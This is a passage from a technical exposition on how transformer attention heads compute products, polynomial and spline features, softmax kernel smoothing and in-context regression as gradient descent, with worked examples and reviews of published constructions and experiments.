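If the chosen inner product is negative, the ReLU removes it along with the unwanted scores. Havrilla and Liao avoid this by adding a constant $A$ to the product inside the data kernels and subtracting it in the feed-forward layer. To add $A$, they give the query and key matrices one more row each, which produces 1 in the query and $A$ in the key.

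For example, if the third token's data is changed to $(0, -2)$, then $x_2 \cdot x_3 = -2$. Every inner product in the new table is at most 4 in absolute value, so $A = 4$ is enough to make the chosen score non-negative. The largest data score is now 8 instead of 4, so $C$ has to double to 60. The second token then receives $-2 + 4 = 2$, and the feed-forward layer subtracts 4 to give $-2$.

A feed-forward layer applies the same weights to every token, but here it must subtract 4 from only one of them. To single out that token, Havrilla and Liao use the position coordinates again. They choose a vector whose inner product with $p_i$ is positive up to some position and negative after it, so that a ReLU can separate the earlier tokens from the later ones. Two such separations isolate any stretch of the prompt. The weights required grow in proportion to $n$.

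A second attention head can replace the feed-forward layer, using the same identity that let two ReLU heads replace one linear head. The second head reverses the sign of the inner product in its data kernels, keeps the same position term, and subtracts its output from the first head's. This method needs no shift, so $C$ has to exceed the same multiple of the largest absolute inner product, but it uses twice as many heads.

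### Copying, adding and multiplying

The same head does ordinary arithmetic with other data kernels. Suppose token $t_1$ holds a number $a$ and token $t_2$ holds $b$. Each query and key can also read the constant 1, or any fixed multiple of it.

| Result in token $t_1$ | Query | Key | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copy of $b$ | $1$ | $b$ | $b$ |
| Scaled and shifted copy | $(1, 1)$ | $(cb, e)$ | $cb + e$ |
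| Sum | $(a, 1)$ | $(1, b)$ | $a + b$ |
| Product | $a$ | $b$ | $ab$ |

If the result can be negative, the designer also needs the shift or the second head. A token can square a number by multiplying it by itself. A head can also add two numbers through the residual stream by copying $b$ into the coordinate that already holds $a$, which leaves $a + b$ there.

Attention has an advantage over feed-forward layers in multiplication. A feed-forward layer with ReLUs computes a piecewise linear function, so it can only approximate a product, whereas an attention score is itself a product. Havrilla and Liao multiply $d$ numbers exactly in about $\log_2 d$ layers by multiplying them in pairs and repeating with the results, so eight numbers take three layers.

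Their layout puts only one data value in each token, so some inner products need many heads. To find the squared distance between a $D$-dimensional input $x$ and a fixed point $c$, they use $D$ heads to subtract the coordinates of $c$, $D$ more in the next layer to square the differences, and $D - 1$ in a third to add them up. If one token column held all of $x$, a single head would be enough, because the query and the key could both be $x - c$ and the token's score with itself would be the squared distance.

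Shen, Havrilla and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers for Learning on Noisy and Task-Level Manifolds*, add division and other operations to the list. Unlike the operations in the table, division cannot be computed exactly on a whole interval. A fixed network of ReLUs, sums and products computes a piecewise polynomial function, and $1/x$ is not a polynomial on any interval.

### Polynomial and spline features

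One use of exact products is in-context regression when the label is not a linear function of the input. In *Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers*, Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2026) build a transformer whose earlier layers use the Interaction Lemma to compute features of each input, such as $1, x, x^2, \dots, x^d$. A single linear attention head, of a kind discussed below with linear regression, then fits a linear combination of these features to the labels.

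Each token holds one input $x_i$, its label, and empty rows for the powers. The first layer copies 1 and $x_i$ into the top rows, and the next multiplies $x_i$ by itself. Another layer multiplies $x_i^2$ by $x_i$ and by $x_i^2$, which gives the third and fourth powers, and the next would give the fifth to the eighth. Each layer doubles the highest power, so the depth grows as $\log d$. The features are exact apart from rounding. The prediction's only other errors come from the limited number of examples and from the part of the function that no polynomial of degree $d$ can fit.

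Hsu and colleagues treat splines, which are functions made of polynomial pieces joined at points called knots, in the same way. The features for straight-line pieces are tent-shaped functions, and with knots one unit apart each is a shifted copy of

$$B_1(x) = \text{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x - 1) + \text{ReLU}(x - 2).$$

At $x = 1.5$, for example, it equals $1.5 - 1 + 0 = 0.5$. Three heads compute the three terms and add them in the same workspace coordinate. They need no shift because here the ReLU is part of the target function. For quadratic pieces, one layer computes the ReLUs, and the next squares them and combines them with weights 1, −3, 3 and −1.

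Straight-line features do not require attention, because an ordinary feed-forward layer can compute $\text{ReLU}(x - t)$ for any fixed $t$ and for every token at once. Hsu and colleagues use attention instead to show that it can supply all the nonlinearity. The exact powers are the stronger example, because a feed-forward layer with ReLUs cannot produce them.

The construction is very wide because it uses a separate head for each operation at each token. With 128 examples and one test input, there are 129 tokens. A polynomial of degree 4 takes five operations per token (copying 1, copying $x$, and forming three powers), so the features take 645 heads. Hsu and colleagues remark that the design almost certainly uses more heads than are needed in practice. They also attribute to this design a factor in their error bound that grows as the square root of the number of examples.

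Most of those heads are unnecessary. All 129 heads that form $x_i^2$ have the same data kernels and differ only in the token they select. Since each token interacts only with itself, one head can serve them all with the score

$$S_{ij} = x_i \cdot x_j + C\,p_i \cdot p_j - C.$$

The position term equals $C$ when $i = j$ and is smaller otherwise. In the running example with $C = 30$, the diagonal scores are 1, 2 and 4 and all the others are negative, so a single head gives every token its own squared length. This reduces the number of heads from 645 to five. If the product needs a shift, the feed-forward layer can subtract the same constant from every token and no longer has to identify particular tokens. Because the number of heads no longer depends on the number of examples, the square-root factor in the error bound should also disappear, leaving at most logarithmic terms. More generally,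 one head with a suitable rotation can compute the inner products for all pairs that are the same distance apart.

### What the trained networks show

Hsu and colleagues also trained networks on random polynomials of degree 4, with inputs between −1 and 1. They compared three kinds of four-layer transformer. The first follows the construction, with three layers of ReLU attention and a final linear head. The second uses linear attention throughout, and the third uses softmax attention. The prompts contained the position vectors, the constant 1 and the empty rows that the construction needs.

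The test error of the ReLU network fell as the number of examples and the number of training prompts grew, consistent with the theoretical upper bounds. The error fell about as fast as $1/L$, where $L$ is the number of training prompts, although the theory only guarantees $1/\sqrt{L}$. The softmax network did about as well as the ReLU network. The all-linear network had a similar error with few examples or prompts, but improved more slowly as their number grew.

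They then varied the architecture:

- Four heads per layer, whatever the number of examples, gave similar scaling to a number of heads that grew with the examples.
- A single head per layer gave worse scaling, most noticeably in the all-linear network.
- Without feed-forward layers, the errors were slightly higher but still fell well with more data.
- On functions made of straight pieces, two layers of attention alone were enough for the ReLU and softmax networks, while the all-linear network did noticeably worse.

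These results support the claim that attention with some nonlinearity can learn nonlinear regression without feed-forward layers. They are weak evidence that the trained networks use the Interaction Lemma, because Hsu and colleagues measured only test error and did not examine the trained weights. The softmax networks did equally well, although they cannot run the construction as written because softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero. Low error therefore does not show that a network uses the designed mechanism.

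The trained ReLU network could not have used the literal construction, because at 128 examples it had 16 heads in each of its three ReLU layers, or 48 in all, and the design has 645. The version with one head per operation would fit easily. It would fit even in the networks with one head per layer, because the constant and $x$ are already in the token columns and three successive heads can form $x^2$, $x^3$ and $x^4$. This does not show that training would find such weights. For inputs between −1 and 1 and a shift of 1, the quarter-circle codes at 129 tokens require a $C$ of about 27,000.

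### Reading the weights

Hsu and colleagues present their construction as an example of a transformer with interpretable weights. For the data kernels this is a fair description. They have very few nonzero entries, which show which coordinates the head multiplies, and the output-value matrix shows where the result goes. A reader who knows the position code can also recover the chosen pair. In the running example, the position part of the query-key matrix is

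$$30\, p_2\, p_3^T = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 15 \\ 0 & 25.98 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix's nonzero column points at 60 degrees, the second token's angle, and both of its rows point at 90 degrees, the third token's angle.

The size of the weights, however, is a poor guide to what they do. The query-key matrix in this example has singular values 30, 30, 1 and 1, which measure how strongly it acts in each direction. The two large values belong to the position term and the constant, and the two small ones to the data. Keeping only the two large directions preserves 99.9 percent of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. But the chosen pair's score is then zero and all the others are negative, so the simplified head outputs nothing. In longer prompts, the data account for an even smaller share of that sum.

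Removing parts one at a time can also mislead. If the researcher deletes the constant $-C$ and leaves the rest, the second token receives $16 + 27.98 + 32 = 75.98$ instead of 2, and the other tokens receive large numbers too. The researcher might conclude from the size of this effect that the constant carries most of the information in the head, but it only cancels another large number.

Using a separate head for each operation at each position makes every head easy to describe but hides the overall structure. Someone who examined the 645 heads without the proof would have to notice that they form five groups of 129, each repeating one operation at different positions. The weights also work only up to a fixed prompt length, because later tokens have no heads to compute their features. The five-head version computes the same features with one head per operation, so describing the heads largely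 describes the algorithm.

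## What softmax does to inner products, and how to recover them

The constructions so far use linear or ReLU attention. Suppose instead that a softmax head compares the data coordinates, with the query-key matrix scaled to $M = \beta I$, where $\beta$ is a positive number that the designer chooses. The attention weights are then

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\beta G_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(\beta G_{ik})}.$$

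### The number that each row loses

Adding a constant to every score in a row multiplies the softmax's numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the weights do not change. For example, a token with inner products (1, 2, 2) gets the same weights as one with inner products (0, 1, 1). The differences between inner products can still be recovered from the weights, because the logarithm of $A_{ij}/A_{ik}$ is $\beta(G_{ij} - G_{ik})$. The row construction with one-hot codes therefore preserves every difference within a row, but not the overall level of the inner products.

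The column construction does worse because softmax divides each token's entry by the sum of that token's own row. At $\beta = 1$, with the flag on the first token of the running example, the first two tokens receive 0.42 and 0.16, although both have inner product 1 with $x_1$.

An extra token whose data are all zero repairs both constructions. Its inner product with every token is 0, so if $A_{i0}$ is the weight it receives from token $i$,

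$$\log \frac{A_{ij}}{A_{i0}} = \beta G_{ij}.$$

In a model with a causal mask, this dummy token has to come first. Feed-forward layers can only approximate the logarithm, however, and it is often easier to pick $\beta$ so that the weights already have a useful form. Without a dummy token, the second and third tokens of the example have these weights:

| Scale $\beta$ | Token 2, inner products (1, 2, 2) | Token 3, inner products (0, 2, 4) |
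| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | (0.311, 0.344, 0.344) | (0.269, 0.329, 0.402) |
| 1 | (0.155, 0.422, 0.422) | (0.016, 0.117, 0.867) |
| 10 | (0.000, 0.500, 0.500) | (0.000, 0.000, 1.000) |

A longer query has the same effect as a larger $\beta$, since doubling $x_i$ doubles every score in row $i$. One head can therefore average broadly for a token whose $x_i$ is short and pick out a single match for a token whose $x_i$ is long. *Rectifying Magnitude Neglect in Linear Attention* (2025) points out that linear attention lacks this effect once its weights are normalised, because the query's length cancels. In a small image model, dividing each query by its length made the softmax weights much smoother and similar to those of linear attention.

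### Small scores give centred inner products

Write $s_j$ for the inner products in one row, $\bar{s}$ for their mean and $c_j = s_j - \bar{s}$ for the deviations from it. Subtracting the mean does not change the weights, so the exponentials can be expanded in powers of $\beta c_j$. The deviations add up to zero, which removes the first-order term from the denominator and leaves

$$\text{softmax}(\beta s)_j = \frac{1}{n}\Big(1 + \beta c_j + \frac{\beta^2}{2}(c_j^2 - v) + \dots\Big),$$

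where $v$ is the mean of the $c_j^2$. For small $\beta$, the head returns a constant plus a scaled copy of the centred row of the Gram matrix. For the row (1, 2, 2), the centred row is $(-\tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{1}{3})$. At $\beta = 0.1$, subtracting $1/n$ from the weights and multiplying by $n/\beta$ gives (−0.655, 0.328, 0.328). Nearly all of the error comes from the second-order term.

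A second head with the opposite sign removes that term. Changing $\beta$ to $-\beta$ reverses the odd powers in the expansion and leaves the even ones as they are, so

$$\frac{n}{2\beta}\Big(\text{softmax}(\beta s)_j - \text{softmax}(-\beta s)_j\Big) = c_j + O(\beta^2).$$

One head has $M = \beta I$ and an output-value matrix scaled by $n/2\beta$, and the other has the same matrices with both signs reversed. On the same row, the two heads together give (−0.666, 0.333, 0.333).

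When the values are one-hot codes, the constant $1/n$ is known, so a bias could remove it. When the values are labels, the constant term becomes the average label, which differs from prompt to prompt. A head with $M = 0$ computes exactly that average, so subtracting that head's output would remove the term, but the second-order error would remain. *ZeroS* (2026) instead proposes changing the architecture by dropping the constant from the softmax weights. The weights then add up to zero and can be negative, but the output no longer includes the average of the values.

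He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, use the two-head formula with labels as values. Since

$$G_{ij} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_k G_{ik} = x_i \cdot (x_j - \bar{x}),$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the keys' data, centring the scores amounts to centring the data. Both they and von Oswald and colleagues found trained regression heads that form pairs of nearly opposite sign.

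The dummy token recovers the raw inner products here too, without a logarithm. If its value is $(-1, -1, -1)$ and the other tokens keep their one-hot codes, entry $j$ of the output is $A_{ij} - A_{i0}$. The subtraction cancels both the constant and the row's mean. With four keys, $\beta = 0.1$ and two heads of opposite sign, the scaled output for the second token of the running example is (1.000, 1.997, 1.997), while the exact inner products are (1, 2, 2).

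Making $\beta$ smaller reduces the error of the expansion, but it also increases the output scale $n/2\beta$, which magnifies any rounding of the attention weights. With three keys, these weights are near one third, where bfloat16 numbers are about 0.002 apart. At $\beta = 0.01$ the scale is 150, so one rounding step in a weight changes the result by about 0.3, which is as large as some of the entries. The scale also depends on the number of keys, which differs for each token under a causal mask.

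A softmax head's total output can be close to that of linear attention even when its individual weights are not. *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning* (2024) analyses a single softmax head in a regression task with far more examples than data dimensions. For a query $q$ of moderate length, the softmax-weighted average of the example inputs is close to $q$. The linear average $\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_j (x_j \cdot q)\, x_j$ is also close to $q$, so both heads make nearly the same prediction. The argument relies on averaging over many examples, and it fails when the number of examples is only a fixed multiple of the dimension.

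Higher powers of the inner products contribute to softmax's performance in language models. *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention* (2025) tests attention that uses only the first few terms of the exponential's power series. With one term, the training loss matched that of linear attention. The loss fell as terms were added, and with terms up to the tenth power it was almost the same as for softmax. Several existing variants of linear attention also improved with extra terms but never quite matched softmax.

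### Large scores look up the best match

When $\beta$ is large, a head acts as a lookup table. Suppose that token $b$ has the highest score in a row and that every other score is lower by at least a gap $\Delta$, before scaling. Each other token's weight is at most $e^{-\beta\Delta}$ times that of $b$, so the total weight on the wrong tokens is at most

$$(n-1)\, e^{-\beta \Delta}.$$

If no value vector is longer than $V$, the head's output differs from the best match's value by at most $2V$ times this weight. To keep the misplaced weight below $\delta$, it is enough to take

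$$\beta \geq \frac{1}{\Delta} \log \frac{n-1}{\delta}.$$

The third token of the running example has scores (0, 2, 4), with a gap of 2 between the top two. The total weight on tokens other than the best match is 0.13 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.00005 at $\beta = 5$. The second token's highest score is tied between itself and $x_3$, so its weights approach (0, ½, ½) as $\beta$ grows.

Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) use such lookups in *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*. They choose the weights of a softmax transformer so that it runs simple computer programs when its output is repeatedly fed back in as input. Each position has a binary code of $\log_2 n$ entries, each 1 or −1. A "scratchpad" token, which holds intermediate results, also carries the code of the memory location it needs. The head compares only these codes, so the gap does not depend on what the memory contains.

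Because the same matrix produces queries and keys, the scratchpad token matches both itself and the memory location. The two scores are equal, so the head returns the average of the two tokens' contents. A feed-forward layer doubles this average and subtracts the scratchpad's own content, which leaves the content of the memory location.

Giannou and colleagues show that the error over the whole table of weights is at most $\epsilon$ if

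$$\beta \geq \log \frac{n^3}{\epsilon}.$$

For 1,024 tokens and an error of 0.001, this gives $\beta \approx 28$. A single row with no tie needs a $\beta$ of only about 7 by the bound above, since two codes that differ in one sign have a gap of 2. The quarter-circle codes of the Interaction Lemma would need a far larger $\beta$, because the gap between neighbouring positions shrinks as $1/n^2$.

Lookup errors can also be corrected when the stored numbers are known to be bits. Giannou and colleagues add a feed-forward step that rounds every noisy entry to the nearest allowed value, so small errors do not build up from one cycle to the next. Inner products cannot be corrected this way because they can take any real value. A lookup also discards the winning score, so all queries that match the same token receive the same value, however close the match was. This suits tasks that depend on the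 matched token's content, as in the lookup heads of trained language models. A designer who needs the inner product itself has to compute it in a separate step, which Giannou and colleagues' machine can do because its functions include matrix multiplication.

### Moderate scores and the Gaussian kernel

Between these extremes, softmax compares tokens by distance as well as by length. Expanding $\|x - y\|^2$ gives the identity

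$$\exp(x \cdot y) = \exp\Big(-\frac{\|x-y\|^2}{2}\Big)\, \exp\Big(\frac{\|x\|^2}{2}\Big)\, \exp\Big(\frac{\|y\|^2}{2}\Big).$$

The first factor is a Gaussian kernel, which equals 1 when the points coincide and falls off with distance. The second depends only on the query, so it cancels when softmax divides by the row's sum. The third depends on the key, so it cancels only if all the keys have the same length. In that case, softmax attention is exactly Gaussian smoothing, where each token receives an average of the values that gives the most weight to tokens whose keys are closest to its query. For general $\beta$, the width of the Gaussian is $1/\sqrt{\beta}$.

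Serret, Cortinovis and colleagues (2026) also treat the exponentiated scores as kernel values in *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods*. For a head dimension of 64, the usual division by $\sqrt{d_h}$ gives $\beta = 1/8$ and a kernel width of about 2.8 in the units of the queries and keys.

The keys in the running example do not have equal lengths, and the difference is large. The second token is at squared distance 1 from $x_1$ and 2 from $x_3$. At $\beta = 1$ its weights are:

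| Key | Squared length | Gaussian kernel | Gaussian weight | Softmax weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| $x_2$ | 2 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| $x_3$ | 4 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.42 |

Softmax gives the most distant token as much weight as the second token gives itself, because $x_3$ is long.

A designer can correct this by subtracting half of each key's squared length from its score:

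$$S_{ij} = x_i \cdot x_j - \tfrac{1}{2}\|x_j\|^2.$$

This is still a bilinear form if each token column also contains a constant 1 for the query to read and the squared length for the key to read. For the second token, the scores become 0.5, 1 and 0, which softmax turns into the Gaussian weights in the table. An earlier layer can compute the squared lengths, for example with the single ReLU head that gives every token its score with itself.

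Normalisation layers give every token column the same length before it reaches the head, apart from a learned rescaling of the coordinates. If the three data vectors are scaled to length 1, the second token's softmax weights are (0.30, 0.40, 0.30), which match a Gaussian kernel on the scaled data. But scaling changes the distances, making $x_1$ and $x_3$ equally far from $x_2$. Columns of equal length can also have keys of different lengths, since $W_K$ may use only some coordinates. Some recent models address this more directly by normalising the queries and keys inside the head.

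### Transformers built to do kernel regression

If the values are labels, Gaussian smoothing becomes a classical method of prediction, the Nadaraya–Watson estimator. It predicts the label of a new input as the average of the known labels, weighted by the kernel:

$$\hat{y} = \frac{\sum_i \exp(-\|x_{n+1} - x_i\|^2/h^2)\, y_i}{\sum_i \exp(-\|x_{n+1} - x_i\|^2/h^2)}.$$

The bandwidth $h$ sets how far away an example can be and still count.

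In *Understanding In-Context Learning on Structured Manifolds*, Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025) construct a transformer that computes this estimator exactly, with five layers and up to $nD$ heads per layer for $n$ examples in $D$ dimensions. The first four layers use ReLU attention. For each example, they set up an extra token containing the label and the negative squared distance from the new input, divided by $h^2$. A single softmax head then uses these scaled distances as its scores and the labels as its values. The ReLU layers therefore compute the inner products, and softmax only exponentiates and normalises.

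The identity for the Gaussian kernel allows a much smaller design. The squared length of the new input cancels, so one softmax head with scores $(2\, x_{n+1} \cdot x_i - \|x_i\|^2)/h^2$ gives the same prediction. This requires an earlier layer to compute the squared lengths and a mask to hide the new input's own key.

From the larger construction, Shen, Hsu and colleagues derive an error bound for functions on a surface of dimension $d$ inside the $D$-dimensional space. For functions with bounded slope and $\Gamma$ training tasks, the mean squared error is at most of order

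$$\frac{n D^3}{\sqrt{\Gamma}} + n^{-2/(2+d)},$$

up to logarithmic factors. The first term is the cost of learning the method from a limited number of tasks. The second is the error of the estimator itself, and no method can improve on its rate. On a two-dimensional surface, four times as many examples halve the second term. The bound applies to the network with the lowest training error among those of the given size, which ordinary training may not find.

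Nadaraya–Watson averages do not fit the examples closely. If the three tokens of the running example have labels 1, 0 and 0, a Gaussian of width 1 predicts 0.59 at $x_1$ itself. Kernel ridge regression corrects for the overlap between examples. It predicts $\sum_i w_i K(x_i, x_{N+1})$, where $K(x, x')$ is the Gaussian kernel and the coefficients $w$ solve

$$(K + \lambda I)\, w = y.$$

Here $K$ also stands for the matrix of kernel values between the $N$ examples, and $\lambda > 0$ limits how closely the prediction fits noisy labels. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the prediction at $x_1$ approaches 1.

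Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Can Implement Preconditioned Richardson Iteration for In-Context Gaussian Kernel Regression*, solve this system with softmax attention. Richardson iteration starts from $w = 0$ and repeatedly adds a multiple of the remaining error. Softmax does not deliver $K$ itself but $D^{-1}K$, where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of row sums. They therefore multiply the whole system by $D^{-1}$, which leaves the solution unchanged, and iterate

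$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\, D^{-1}\big(y - (K + \lambda I)\, w\big)$$

with a fixed step size $\eta$. Each token column stores its own coefficient $w_i$. A softmax head with the coefficients as values computes $D^{-1}Kw$, which combines information from different tokens. The other terms involve only one token at a time, so feed-forward layers can approximate them.

The feed-forward layers need the row sums, which softmax removes by normalising. Yan and colleagues recover them with a dummy token whose data are zero. If the dummy's kernel value before normalisation is 1 and its attention weight is $u$, then the other kernel values add up to $(1-u)/u$, and the required reciprocal is $u/(1-u)$. A feed-forward layer approximates $u/(1-u)$ with a piecewise linear function. The token columns also contain the squared lengths of the data, which are unnecessary when the inputs have unit length.

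With $L$ iterations, the construction has $2L + 5$ layers with one head each: three to prepare, two for each iteration and two to read out the prediction. For error $\varepsilon$, $L$ grows as $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, because each iteration shrinks the error by at least a constant factor. The width of the feed-forward layers grows as $\sqrt{N/\varepsilon}$, so reducing the error a hundredfold makes them ten times wider.

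These bounds assume that $\lambda$ grows in proportion to $N$. If the label noise stays the same as $N$ grows, the best $\lambda$ is the noise variance, which does not grow. The sufficient number of iterations is then of order $N \log(N/\varepsilon)$, and the sufficient width is of order $N^{11/4}/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Multiplying by $D^{-1}$ allows one step size to be used for prompts of different lengths, but it did not reduce the number of iterations in the reported tests.

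Yan and colleagues also trained 12-layer, 8-head networks on random functions with up to 40 noisy examples. They fitted a linear readout to each layer and found that the readout's predictions came closer to exact kernel ridge regression with depth. Longer prompts needed more layers. Networks with random weights did not show this trend. When the regression used a different kernel from the one that had generated the data, agreement rose at first but declined in the later layers.

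This is good evidence about what the networks compute, but not about how they compute it. The late layers resembled the late steps of five different solvers about equally well, since all five converge to the same answer. Yan and colleagues say their measure cannot identify the algorithm. The layer count is also a reason for doubt, because twelve layers allow only three iterations of the construction.

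### Learned scores compared with a Gaussian kernel

Shen, Hsu and colleagues trained transformers on 50,000 regression tasks with inputs on the unit sphere in three dimensions and target functions that were random combinations of ten smooth patterns. On 5,000 test prompts, they then measured how strongly the last layer's attention scores between the new input $x_{n+1}$ and each example $x_i$ correlated with the kernel $\exp(-\|x_{n+1} - x_i\|^2)$.

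| Examples in the prompt | Mean correlation | Standard deviation | Mean p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| 16 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| 32 | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.03 |

The mean correlation for 32 examples is the lowest but the most informative, because correlations between short lists are often large by chance. For four pairs of unrelated normal numbers, the average absolute correlation is 0.5. The mean for four examples also seems to leave out the negative correlations, as the paper's histograms do. About 8 percent of those prompts had a zero or negative correlation, and the reported mean of 0.86 and standard deviation of 0.21 would be impossible if they were included. Including them would bring the mean below 0.8.

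The results show that the last layer gives more weight to nearby examples, but not that its weights follow a Gaussian kernel specifically. All the inputs have length 1, so the kernel is an increasing function of the inner product. For points spread evenly over the sphere, the plain inner product has a correlation of about 0.90 with this kernel, which is higher than any of the learned scores. Correlation also does not change when a constant is added or the scale changes, so it cannot distinguish raw inner products from softmax weights with a small $\beta$.

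Testing inputs of different lengths would separate these possibilities better, as would testing functions that depend on only some directions of the input. Shen, Cloninger and colleagues (2026) study such functions in *Transformers as Adaptive Kernel Learners across Tasks for In-Context Learning*. The ideal kernel measures distance only along the relevant directions, $\exp(-\|U^T(x_{n+1} - x_i)\|^2/h^2)$, where the columns of $U$ span those directions. A head can compute this kernel if its query-key matrix is proportional to $UU^T$ and it corrects for the lengths of the keys. Shen and colleagues report a strong correlation between this kernel and the final layer's scores, which suggests that training adapts the comparison to the task.

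The evidence from language is much weaker. Shen, Hsu and colleagues fed five sentences to GPT-2, sorted the attention weights of one head in its last layer from largest to smallest, and observed that the curves had a kernel-like shape. Any positive weights sorted this way would form a descending curve, so these curves do not show whether the head compares tokens by distance.

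## Regression from inner products: the designed weights and the trained ones

In the Nadaraya–Watson construction, the values are labels and the weights are exponentiated inner products. Without the exponential and the normalisation, the head outputs a sum of labels weighted by inner products. Von Oswald and colleagues showed that this sum is the prediction of a linear model after one step of gradient descent. They also trained heads of the same kind on regression tasks, so the designed weights can be compared with the trained ones.

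### One gradient step in one head

The prompt contains $N$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with a label $y_i$, and a query $x_q$ whose label is unknown. A linear model predicts $w \cdot x$, and gradient descent improves $w$ in steps that go down the slope of the loss

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2N} \sum_{i=1}^N (w \cdot x_i - y_i)^2.$$

At $w = 0$ the gradient is $-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i$. One step with learning rate $\eta$ therefore gives

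$$w = \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_i y_i x_i, \qquad w \cdot x_q = \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_i y_i\, (x_i \cdot x_q).$$

For a linear head to compute this sum, its scores must be inner products and its values must be labels. Let each token column be $(x_i, y_i)$, with a zero in the query's label coordinate. The matrices are

$$W_Q = W_K = \begin{pmatrix} I_m & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_O = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ \eta/N \end{pmatrix}.$$

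The query-key matrix is the same as in the row and column constructions, but here the head is meant to mix the inner products. The output-value matrix has a single nonzero entry, $-\eta/N$, which reads the label and writes to the label coordinate.

Because of the minus sign, the query token ends up with the negative of the prediction, and the readout has to reverse it. In the example tokens, the same sign turns each label $y_i$ into the residual $y_i - w \cdot x_i$, which the next gradient step needs. To start from nonzero weights $W_0$, a designer can have the value matrix compute $W_0 x - y$ instead of $-y$.

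In the running example, suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ have labels 2 and 3 and that $x_3$ is the query. The inner products with the query are 0 and 2, so the prediction is

$$\frac{\eta}{2}(2 \cdot 0 + 3 \cdot 2) = 3\eta.$$

With $\eta = 1$, the head changes the three token columns as follows:

$$(1,0 \mid 2) \to (1,0 \mid -0.5), \qquad (1,1 \mid 3) \to (1,1 \mid -1), \qquad (0,2 \mid 0) \to (0,2 \mid -3).$$

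The correct answer is $2(3 - 2) = 2$, because $x_3 = 2(x_2 - x_1)$ and the function that fits these labels is linear. A learning rate of $\eta = \tfrac{2}{3}$ would give that answer. With $x_1$ as the query, however, the prediction is $2.5\eta$, which equals the correct 2 only when $\eta = 0.8$, so no learning rate makes the single step right for every query.

Exact least squares uses the Gram matrix of the examples, $K$, and the vector $k$ of their inner products with the query:

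$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad k = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad k^T K^{-1} y = \begin{pmatrix} -2 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix} = 2.$$

The single step replaces $K^{-1}$ with a multiple of the identity, so it ignores the overlap between the two examples. The first example has inner product zero with the query, but its correct coefficient is −2, because its label determines how much of the second example's label comes from the direction the two share.

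### Stacked layers and the inverse of the Gram matrix

Since one layer leaves residuals in the label coordinates, a second layer with the same weights takes another gradient step. From the second layer on, the query's own label coordinate is no longer zero, so a mask has to leave the query out of the keys. Write $s = \eta/N$. Each layer multiplies the vector of residuals by $I - sK$, and after $T$ layers the prediction is

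$$\hat{y}_T = k^T \Big( s \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} (I - sK)^t \Big)\, y.$$

The sum in brackets is the matrix version of a geometric series. It approaches $K^{-1}$ as layers are added if $s$ is less than 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of $K$. With more examples than dimensions, $K$ has no inverse, but the prediction still converges to the least-squares prediction.

In the example the eigenvalues are 2.62 and 0.38, so $\eta$ has to stay below about 1.53. With $\eta = 1$, the layers give:

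| Layers | Residuals of the two examples | Prediction for $x_3$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2, 3 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.5, −1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.25, 0.25 | 2 |
| 3 | 0, −0.125 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 0.063, 0 | 2.125 |
| 8 | 0.020, −0.012 | 2.063 |
| 16 | 0.004, −0.002 | 2.011 |

The value after two layers is exact only by coincidence, since the implied weight vector is still (1.75, 1) and the correct one is (2, 1). In the long run each layer reduces the error by only 19 percent, because the small eigenvalue makes progress slow in one direction. Gradient descent converges slowly whenever the eigenvalues differ greatly in size.

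### What a single trained head learned

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear head on random regression tasks with 10 examples in 10 dimensions. They drew the inputs uniformly between −1 and 1 and the true weights from a normal distribution, added no noise to the labels, and generated new tasks at every training step. They compared the trained head with the designed one, whose learning rate they chose to give the lowest loss over 10,000 tasks.

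On 10,000 validation tasks, the two heads' predictions agreed almost perfectly. So did their sensitivities, meaning how much each prediction changes with each coordinate of the query. Since both heads are linear in the query, these sensitivities are the weight vectors the heads have implicitly fitted.

Von Oswald and colleagues then compared the weights themselves. Dividing a linear head's query-key matrix by a number and multiplying its output-value matrix by the same number does not change the head's output. To make the weights comparable, they divided the trained query-key matrix by the average of its diagonal and rescaled the output-value matrix to match. The rescaled weights looked like the designed ones. A head whose matrix products were halfway between the trained and designed ones had the same loss as either head.

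The designed and trained heads also failed in the same way. Both lost accuracy at the same rate on inputs larger than those in training. Both diverged when applied repeatedly, but reduced the loss steadily for 50 steps when every update was multiplied by 0.75. Heads trained on several thousand tasks resembled gradient descent, but heads trained on a fixed set of 128 did not.

This evidence is unusually direct because it covers the weights as well as the behaviour. But in this set-up the best single gradient step predicts poorly, leaving about half of the variance of the labels unexplained, although ten noiseless examples determine the answer exactly. The name "gradient descent" also adds little at this depth. As von Oswald and colleagues point out, one step from zero is the same formula as kernel smoothing without normalisation, with the inner product as the kernel. The two descriptions differ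 only in deeper models, where gradient descent updates the residuals and a smoother does not.

### Deeper models and the transformed data

Linear models with several layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. Von Oswald and colleagues found that a variant they call GD++ described them well. In GD++ each layer takes a gradient step and also transforms the data:

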